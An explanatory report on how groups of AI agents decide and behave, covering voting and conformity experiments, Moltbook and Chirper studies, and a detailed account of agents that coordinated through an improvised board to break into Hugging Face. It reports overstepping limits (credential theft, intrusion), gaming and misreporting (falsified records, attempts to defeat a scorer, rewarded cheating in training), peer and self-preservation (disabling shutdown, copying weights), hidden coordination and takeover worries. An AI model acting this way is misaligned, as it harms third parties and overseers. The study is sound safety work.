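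Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split can be less dangerous than agreement on a false belief, because some agents still have the right answer and could correct the others. A split group would also find it harder to carry out one harmful plan. But large groups were harder to correct. In games with the German flag, giving one-eighth of the agents a clear piece of it raised accuracy by 40 percentage points in groups of 8, but only about 17 in groups of 128.

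### When independence and diversity help

If every agent can see all the evidence, the simplest protection is to collect their answers before they see one another's. This removes errors caused by copying, but not errors from shared training. If each agent has only some of the evidence, they have to talk. They would probably judge better if they reported what they had seen before giving their conclusions, since a conclusion can spread without the evidence for it. A false belief spread this way among OpenAI's agents during the attack on Hugging Face.

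Mixing models helps if they make different mistakes. In flag games where all eight agents could see one another's answers, teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. Individually, the two models identified about the same number of flags. But GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece of the flag it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that the piece ruled out. When its own piece was unclear and its memory was full of a conflicting answer from other agents, GPT-5.4 often looked for a third country that fitted the piece, while GPT-4o tended to adopt the answer it had heard.

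Goel and colleagues found a similar benefit in training. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. This raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more when their mistakes had initially differed more from the smaller models' mistakes. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say that proving the cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

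How much agents should trust one another depends on how they communicate. When everyone in the flag game could see all the answers, telling agents to take those answers more seriously raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked only in pairs, accuracy was highest when trust was fairly high but below the maximum, because with more trust they spread too many mistakes. How agents respond to false reports also depends on the model. Pavlova and Tanaka gave single agents a piece of a flag that could belong to only one country, then filled their memory with reports naming another. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to what they had seen, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it more readily as false reports accumulated.

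None of these measures corrects a mistake that every member makes. If all the models learned the same false claim about a filter, a mixed team whose members voted independently would still approve the filter. Someone would have to test it to find the mistake.

### When a majority contradicts itself

A group can combine even accurate judgements into a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents agree to carry out a plan only if it works and is permitted.

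| | Does the plan work? | Is it permitted? | Should we act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each agent's are consistent. The group acts if it votes on the two conditions and follows the result, but not if it votes directly on the action. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem as the discursive dilemma. They proved that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, treats all members equally, and decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

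So the voting procedure can determine what the group does, and it also affects how often the group is wrong. Suppose three agents judge two conditions, whether a plan works and whether it is permitted, and each agent is right 80% of the time on each condition, with independent errors. When a plan works and is permitted, the group acts 80% of the time if it votes on the conditions and 70% if it votes on the action. When a plan works but is forbidden, the group wrongly acts 9% of the time if it votes on the conditions and 7% if it votes on the action. A group that votes on the conditions rejects fewer good plans but approves more forbidden ones. If a forbidden act could cost lives, the group should probably vote on the action, or require more than a majority.

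A group that votes separately on three conditions can adopt a plan that every member opposes. If each of three agents doubts a different condition, each condition passes by two votes to one, although no agent thinks all three are met. A company could build such a procedure by accident. Some agents might check whether new software works, others whether it is secure and others whether it is legal. A program could then release the software if a majority said yes to each question, without any agent having to judge the whole plan.

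### Moral judgement after discussion

Deciding whether a plan is permitted may involve moral judgement as well as rules. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas to consider alone or in groups of two or three instances of the same model. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement. Afterwards, each agent reflected privately and rated the moral acceptability of the proposed act from 1 to 7.

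Discussion made agents more accepting of personal harm for the greater good, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Their ratings of impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, didn't change significantly. In the statistical model for personal dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. If a lone agent would rate an act 5 or higher half the time, an agent in a group would do so about 64% of the time. All six language models became more accepting of personal harm in groups, although GPT-4.1's change was significant only in groups of three.

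Human groups shift in a similar way. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes the human shift to closer attention to consequences. The cause seemed to vary between models. Some became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, and others became more willing to break moral rules.

The shift doesn't clearly make the agents' judgement worse. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on total well-being, might call it an improvement, while a doctor who has sworn not to harm patients would not. The agents also only rated hypothetical acts. They remained concerned with saving people, so the result isn't evidence that discussion turns them against humanity.

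Still, a group that accepts harm more readily has to be right about the benefits. If agents wrongly conclude that cutting off one town's power will save a hospital elsewhere, a group that accepts the sacrifice would cut the power, while an agent with a firm rule against harming people might refuse.

### Accurate beliefs and bad aims

The jury theorem applies to aims only if there is a right answer that each voter is more likely than not to find. Suppose each of 101 agents independently has a 60% chance of preferring a cheap plan for an intensive-care unit to one that misses fewer cases of sepsis. The majority will prefer the cheap plan 98% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for a factual question, but here the larger group is only more likely to choose the cheap plan, and knows no more than a single agent about which plan is better.

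Diversity affects estimates and priorities differently. When agents estimate the cost of a plan, their errors can cancel out. But if half the agents care mainly about cost and half mainly about patients, averaging their views produces a compromise, which could be better or worse for patients than either view.

If a group of agents prefers the cheap plan, accurate beliefs would help the group carry it out, but they wouldn't by themselves make the group give more weight to patients.

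## How did OpenAI's agents come to attack Hugging Face together?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do it, and OpenAI had meant to keep them from communicating with one another. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Unlike the agents in the conformity experiments, which only settled on a word or an opinion, these agents carried out a plan they had agreed on.

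OpenAI and a team of three outside investigators each published an account on 26 August. Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the agents' decisions from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

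The investigators had six days on site and far more text than people could read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack. The investigators found errors in its work, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The investigators' message counts are therefore more reliable than their findings about the agents' goals.

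### Impossible tasks and a shared board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

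Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

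On the evening of 8 July, an agent that would call itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. It had noticed that many agents drew software from the same internal store and that it could leave short notes there for them, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

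Those 1,200 agents were a small and non-random sample of the ones OpenAI had launched. Most of them found the board while looking for a way around a task they could not do. According to OpenAI, agents that could work for longer were more likely to take part. The activity on the board therefore shows how persistent agents behaved when they were stuck, and is weaker evidence of how an average agent would behave.

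Other agents had the idea before PHASEONE10841. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes in the store since May, when one asked whether anybody could upload a file it needed. On 6 July, after agents had gained control of the store and overloaded it, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. Agents began building new boards two days later. Erasing the messages had not changed the internal model's weights. The model had been trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks this made the idea more likely to occur to it again.

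### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

The agents held no general vote, and nobody had appointed a leader. About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget for working on it. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. It reasoned that the group was duplicating too much work, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

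Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the main coordinator. The coordinator's share of all assignments fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later, as other agents took on similar roles.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own part of the work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not answering. A teammate had a spare copy, but only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

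The rules did not always restrain the agents. One agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Under such a rule, silence counts as consent, so the outcome depends on how many agents see the message in time. If 20 agents would object to a plan and each has a 5% chance of reading it before the deadline, there is a 64% chance that at least one objects. If a shorter deadline cuts each agent's chance to 1%, the chance of an objection drops to 18%, even though just as many agents oppose the plan.

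Some agents ignored requests to hold. Others accidentally posted under the wrong name, so a few agents began to sign important messages cryptographically to let others check who had sent them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed a total of 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### A false belief about the scorer

Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, any agent on the board could then have passed a task by submitting its flag, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how the agent had obtained it.

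Some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. From it and their instructions, they reasonably but wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had not used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had calculated its flag, because they expected the scorer to find that moment in its record.

This led to large projects in which the main coordinator assigned agents to look for ways to make the programs easier to exploit, alter the transcripts, or interfere with the scorer. These projects made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began.

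Agents that read the same paper could have made the same mistake independently, a correlated error. But agents also passed the mistaken belief to each other in messages. When PHASEONE10841 briefed its successor, it presented the strict scorer as an established obstacle, so the successor could work on getting past the scorer without asking whether OpenAI was using one.

The group was better at correcting mistakes about the agents' sandboxes, which sometimes restarted without warning. An early theory was that the sandboxes were short of memory, but agents dropped it after others reported restarts when little memory was in use. Another agent proposed a pattern in the restarts and predicted when the next wave would come. Its peers rejected the pattern when the prediction failed.

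Agents could observe a restart and tell the others about it, but they could not do this with the scorer, because it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, which ended its run. Several tried to get information to the board after their runs had ended. Most attempts failed, and one of the best revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer. A group of 1,200 agents could therefore keep acting on a false belief for days, even though many of them were looking for evidence about it.

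### From a search for clues to an attack

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold information about the test. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next day, an agent called 38148c found working credentials and shared them. Early on 11 July, it discovered a way to read data it had no right to see. A second agent confirmed this worked and posted instructions. A third decided that the discovery mattered more than its own project, alerted other agents on the board and set up a place to organise the effort.

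Over the following two days, the agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems and copy private data. Some also falsified the records of their own actions.

Wijk and colleagues measured how quickly agents joined the attack by looking at 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it. About 20% were involved when 38148c's discovery was confirmed, and the share soon rose above 90%, though some of these agents may have taken part only briefly. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of all messages and files on the board concerned the attack. Agents divided the work into what they called lanes, and new coordinators assigned other agents to each lane.

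A sudden rise like this could come from conformity, with each agent following the growing majority. It could also come from useful news reaching hundreds of agents that wanted the same thing, each of which would have joined even if it had been the first to hear. The participation figures can't distinguish between these explanations, though one agent said it was continuing because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

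Either way, this was a collective decision in the sense used here. Most of the agents acted because of what others had posted. They did not find the credentials or the way in themselves, and later attackers built on what earlier ones had shared. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. They also caution that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal.

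The group did not decide to stop, either. The main coordinator had hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But most of the group was still working at about 1:30 UTC on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, though they do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

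OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, though there had been earlier signs. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. People ended the attack and repaired the damage, but OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over.

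### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it could find. Most agents had several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
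| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The analysis agent judged that about 60 of the 100 agents were mainly trying to find out about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. The two accounts overlap, since 89 agents showed interest in solutions or records, and the same records could help with both aims. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the analysis agent's labels closely.

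Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because they thought the attack might turn up something useful, often without a clear idea of what. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its task. It reasoned that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it had enough budget left to help others.

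Helping peers ranks last in the table, but it was common on the board as a whole. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some left notes for others as their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues looked for free-riding, in which an agent benefits from others' work while contributing little, and did not notice any.

Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. The main coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run dangerous experiments. One such agent agreed to try to force a restart of its sandbox and said it would report back, but it sent no more messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about losing its chance. Its peers urged it to go ahead, and it eventually agreed, reasoning that its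 own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

That reasoning depended on the false belief about the scorer, which made a pointless sacrifice look worthwhile. Suppose an agent thinks it is poisoned and has only a 2% chance of passing, and that a fatal experiment would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. It would expect the experiment to lose 0.02 passes and gain one. But if every agent could pass by submitting its calculated flag, the experiment would lose about one pass and gain nothing.

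Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had proposed sending information back after submission set up an experiment to try this itself, but removed it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the risk to its score outweighed what the group could learn.

### What the agents thought was permitted

The agents did not mistake the attack for part of the test. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many statements in which agents said that their own or others' conduct went beyond the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised an attack on the test program but not on Hugging Face. The researchers found no agent that concluded the user had authorised the attack on Hugging Face.

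This knowledge rarely stopped the agents. One agent judged that another was doing something malicious and refused to take part, but this did not slow the others. A different agent obtained credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It did neither, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using other stolen credentials.

A veto was more effective in one case. An agent had gained access to an email account and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for permission to use it. It was unsure whether this would amount to manipulating a real person, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the email, arguing that it would be social engineering (deceiving a person to gain access), and the first agent did not send it. 38148c had itself supplied the stolen credentials and found the first way into Hugging Face.

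Agents treated the group as an authority in other ways too. One had direct access to another company's cloud service and noted that the board had not prohibited using it outside Hugging Face. It took this as permission to see what the credentials could do. The agent was respecting a rule made by other agents, who had no right to grant access to anyone's systems.

No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. OpenAI may not have given the agents an obvious way to raise a concern, but they did not look for one. Some reported problems to the board instead. One found a private key and asked the other agents to contain the leak urgently.

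### What training had rewarded

The terms of the outside investigation excluded the question of how training had produced this behaviour, so the evidence on causes comes only from OpenAI. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more frequent. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that some of the attempts it had scored as successful involved cheating.

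In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, though the site gave it no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded. Neither agent had to dislike anyone to learn from these rewards. Training taught the model that if the intended route was closed, searching the surrounding systems for another could earn a reward.

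OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams using an official messaging tool. It believes that the models learned to message each other through improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and that further training reinforced this habit. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

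These findings help explain the July attack. A model that had been rewarded for persistence, teamwork and finding shortcuts was given impossible tasks, a lot of time and a place to leave messages. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI was investigating its own product, and nobody outside the company has tested which of these causes mattered most.

OpenAI says that its customers use models with more safeguards. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, giving a model the instructions and software from OpenAI's products reduced its tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold in some cases. A 100-fold reduction would have left about 7 of the 700 attackers, and perhaps fewer, because most joined only after others had found a way in. But even a few agents can start an attack if one of them makes a discovery that the others can reuse.

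### A warning, a tribe or a test gone wrong

Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, called the attack a major warning shot. Six months earlier, publicly known cheating by AI models had typically involved one agent changing a test or looking up an answer. She felt that the attack, by comparison, was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group might recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more of its work.

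"Halfway" is Cotra's impression, not a measurement. Each later step in her account also requires agents to keep a common aim after their tasks end, and the July agents shared an aim mainly because they were all taking the same test. Some of their knowledge did reach later agents, though. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues also saw signs that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

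Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, whereas a tribe, in his account, has norms that its members copy, ideals they make sacrifices for, and institutions that outlast them. He sees the agents' holds and vetoes as norms, their risky experiments as sacrifices, and their signed messages as an institution.

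The way mailboxes spread among the agents gives his argument some support. When the board became crowded, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt, and its folder slowly filled up. Later that day, a third agent inspected a similar mailbox, saw that it worked, and copied it.

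Other evidence fits the comparison less well. Only 19 of about 1,200 agents signed messages in the period under investigation, and agents broke one another's holds. Morris also writes that the group behaviour emerged spontaneously, but OpenAI says its training had reinforced cooperation and unofficial messaging. Human tribes build trust among people with different histories, but most of these agents were instances of one model. They often understood messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because their training and tasks were so similar.

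The agents may only have been trying to complete their test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, took this view (Fortune, 2026). He said the agent that he and his colleagues had traced "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. The later findings about motives mostly support him. The listed motives all concern the test, the tools or the other agents, and none is a judgement about people. Even the attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer the agents imagined, with very little sign that they meant to fool human investigators.

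The attack is therefore evidence that a group of agents can harm people without first deciding that humanity is a problem. It doesn't support the idea that agents read about human conduct, form that opinion and act on it. The agents harmed Hugging Face as a means to an end. Correcting their false belief about the scorer would probably have prevented the attack, but only because they would no longer have needed to attack. They could already tell that they were intruding on somebody else's systems, and most carried on.

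No one knows how far the agents would have gone. The vetoed email and the servers left running suggest that some agents had limits, but both agents that held back kept working on the attack or with the group behind it. The outside investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm, because OpenAI left that question out of its scope. Answering it would require experiments on the internal model, which OpenAI has since encrypted and closed to its own researchers.

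## Do agents that talk among themselves turn against people?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, and most of their messages were about that test. Agents with no shared task might talk about other things, including people. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum only for AI agents, seemed to show what they would say. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

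One front-page post, from an account called "evil", proposed a "total purge" of humanity. In his Guardian column, Krueger wrote that the account was probably someone's idea of a sick joke. He took the upvotes and sympathetic comments more seriously because he presumed they came from other AIs.

### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

Each agent on Moltbook had a file that described its personality, and its owner could also tell it what to post. For a time, a security flaw let people post directly under any agent's name. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

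Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. The software behind the agents woke each one on a regular cycle, every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated a coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

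An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours has a CoV of 0.18. One that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

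The first figure is probably too low. If an agent wakes every four hours and randomly posts one time in five, its CoV is about 0.89, so Li would not count it as autonomous even if nobody ever prompted it. But an agent that posts on schedule could still be posting opinions that a person wrote into its personality file.

A shutdown of about 44 hours at the start of February should have provided a check, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, which suggests that people returned first. But Li also reports that agents on a regular schedule resumed before their owners did.

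Li then looked for the first post on each of six topics that had drawn press attention. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. Crustafarianism's founding post included the words "63 Prophet seats remain", which reads like a person's joke. The first anti-human post came from an account in the ambiguous middle group. Li could not classify the first posters on the other two topics by their timing.

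Li stresses that none of the topics began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 15.3% of the classified accounts counted as autonomous. Even if autonomous accounts were as likely as others to start a topic, there would be about a 51% chance that none of the four classifiable topics began with one.

Hostile posts were rare. Anti-human content made up 0.43% of posts before the shutdown, or about one in 230, and 0.06% afterwards. Li attributes the fall to the loss of human prompting. But the phrase "my human", which the site's instructions suggested to agents, also fell to about a quarter of its earlier frequency, so the disruption itself may explain part of the fall.

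Krueger was worried by the approval the purge post received, but the number of comments on Moltbook is a poor measure of how many agents held a view. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Another 39% of comments had no author's name. These figures don't show who applauded the purge post, but they make Krueger's presumption much less reliable.

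### Did contact change the agents?

Even if people started the hostile posts, agents that read them could have come to agree. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that Moltbook's agents influenced one another. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The daily average of these lists soon became nearly constant, but individual posts stayed as different from one another as before. A forum with the same mix of philosophy, coding and cryptocurrency every day would produce this pattern.

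Li, Li and Zhou also found that agents largely ignored both the community's feedback and the agents they interacted with. No agent gained lasting influence, and the community did not develop a shared view of which members were important. They attribute what an agent posted to its model or its initial instructions rather than to its social contacts.

They assume that no people took part, which the evidence about Moltbook's accounts contradicts. If an owner chose an agent's subjects, the agent would appear not to adapt, no matter what it read. Their measure captures a post's topic better than its position, so an agent that switched from defending people to condemning them might still produce similar lists of numbers. The site was only three weeks old when they published.

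The agents also had little conversation that could have changed their minds. Ning Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on a post by the first about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. By contrast, the models that changed their positions in the experiments by Geng and colleagues had argued with one partner for up to ten rounds.

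Other studies disagree about whether agents adapt. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents drifted from their assigned roles and shifted their posts towards what earned upvotes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) argues that communities of agents develop distinct ways of writing because similar agents join them, not because members adapt to one another.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, an older site that resembles X, offers a longer record. A person writes a short description of an agent, and the platform then runs it (*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, 2026). *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that about 32,000 of these agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. The agents kept a memory of their past posts and chose whom to follow.

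Agents tended to follow others like themselves. Members of the same community wrote posts that were on average 1.22 times as similar as those of random agents from outside it. Agents could have grown alike after they connected, so Hashemi and Macy also looked at the moment of connection and found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent.

The similarity between connected agents then rose about sixfold over a year. It also rose greatly among 4,805 agents that had started without a description. Over time, agents' posts resembled their original descriptions less. Hashemi and Macy call this evidence consistent with social influence.

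Some of the rise could have come from changes in the lists of trending posts, which all the agents could see, or in the mix of models the platform ran them on. Either change could have made even agents that had never met more alike over the year. A comparison with unconnected pairs over the same months would help separate these effects from the agents' influence on each other.

Humans were the seventh most popular topic on the site, and agents used both #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. These discussions matched the agents' descriptions less closely than discussions of everyday topics did, so people probably hadn't simply written the hostility into the descriptions. The models had presumably been trained on plenty of fiction about machines that rebel, which may have contributed. Talking to each other didn't lead the agents to a single view of people, though, and both camps persisted.

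About 31% of the agents wrote at least one toxic post, according to an automated rating tool. The agents averaged more than 200 posts each, so that threshold is easy to meet. Hashemi and Macy also prompted models to consider the harm an action might do before taking it, and they say this could reduce harmful activity by 42%. If a reminder has that effect, much of the hostility was probably a habit of speech rather than a settled aim.

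### Following the crowd in a controlled experiment

An experiment can separate influence from other causes by giving the same choice to agents with and without information about what others chose. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others, while agents in 16 separate groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received so far.

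In every model, these counts shifted recommendations away from what independent agents chose. Songs recommended early attracted more recommendations, so different groups ended up with different top songs. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D = Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a song's share of recommendations with the counts and q is its share without them. When the songs appeared in random order, the average divergence was about nine times that of people in a similar music-download experiment.

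A ninefold difference in divergence can come from a much smaller difference in choices. If two songs would each get half the recommendations without influence, a 60:40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and an 80:20 split gives 0.19, although the second split is only three times as far from even. The comparison with people is also rough, because the people listened to real music and the agents only read lyrics.

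Moltbook's agents may have seemed unmoved by the crowd because they could scroll past a popular post and write about something else. The agents in the experiment had to choose from a list that showed what the crowd had chosen. If this explanation is right, agents that vote on options in a workplace and see a running count would conform more than agents that chat on a forum. They wouldn't necessarily become hostile, since the crowd can settle on any option.

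### Do models prefer their own kind?

A group could also turn against people if its members favoured AI from the start. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that language models favour communications written by language models. If a model screened job applications, a person who wrote their own could lose out to someone who had a model write theirs.

Such a bias needn't involve loyalty. A model may prefer the clear structure and polished tone that model-written text tends to have, regardless of who wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) used the results of *AI-AI Bias* to check whether each model preferred its own writing to other models' writing. It compared which model had written each text with which had chosen it, and found no detectable preference for a model's own text. This favours style over loyalty to one's own model as the explanation, but it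 doesn't entirely rule out a preference for AI in general. Ruling that out would require a test using texts of the same style with the labels "human" and "AI" swapped.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a bias against people that depends on what an agent believes. In psychology, an outgroup is a group that someone regards as "them" rather than "us". Such a bias could appear or disappear without retraining, because a false statement in an agent's context or memory can be enough to change its beliefs.

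### Protecting other models from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether models would protect another AI by disobeying instructions. The researchers placed eight models in a fictional company called OpenBrain, where a model that did its job properly would cause a second agent to be shut down or lose its weights. In one task, the model had to move files off a server that was about to close, but only files updated in 2025 or later. The other agent's weights were on that server and dated from 2024, so the instructions excluded them. In another task, the model graded the other agent's answers, and a score below a threshold meant the agent would be shut down.

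The researchers didn't ask the model to protect its peer. It learned of their relationship from a record of 47 rounds of trust games, which gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. To allow for ordinary leniency, the researchers subtracted the share of grades the model inflated in a version that didn't mention shutdown. If a model inflated 60% of grades when shutdown was at stake and 20% otherwise, they would count an effect of 40 percentage points.

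All eight models protected peers to some extent, especially peers with good records. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. In one case, it first changed the file's date to meet the rule. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when a peer was present, compared with 1% when alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

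The set-up may have encouraged this. A model that reads a company notice and then a glowing account of its partner could infer that the story is about the partner's fate and act out a role in it. The researchers list role-play, patterns in the training data and an overextended rule against causing harm as possible explanations, alongside a real motive to preserve other models. Kahn also describes research by Google DeepMind in which models almost stopped scheming to save themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the work on peers, answers that her prompts contained no such language. The researchers did tell the model that it couldn't ask for clarification and needed no permission to complete its task, which may have made it bolder.

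The behaviour also appeared in more realistic conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the weights when it ran in Gemini CLI, a product that companies use to build agents. In a follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, some agents discovered that the weights file was almost all zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour.

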